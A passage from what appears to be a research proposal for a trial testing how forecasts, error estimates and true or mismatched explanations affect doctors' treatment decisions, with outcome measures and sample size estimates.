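2. The forecast and a recalibrated chance that it is wrong
3. The forecast, the same chance of error and the main reasons from the hardness measures
4. The forecast, the same chance of error and reasons taken from a different patient

Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of adding reasons to the number. The fourth group would test whether the reasons have to be true of the patient to change decisions, or whether any plausible explanation has the same effect. The researchers would need to tell the participants in that group afterwards that the reasons were false.

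The trial's main outcome should be the share of correct decisions, reported separately for right and wrong forecasts because the citation study found opposite effects for the two. The trial should also count missed and unnecessary treatments separately, record the time per case, and include wrong forecasts with reassuring reasons, where an explanation could do the most harm.

Such a trial would be feasible. Each group would need about 1,470 decisions, or about 123 doctors with 12 cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 65%. It would need more decisions if some doctors are much more accurate than others, and several times as many to detect the same difference using only the cases with wrong forecasts. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians for two groups, so four groups would take roughly twice as many.
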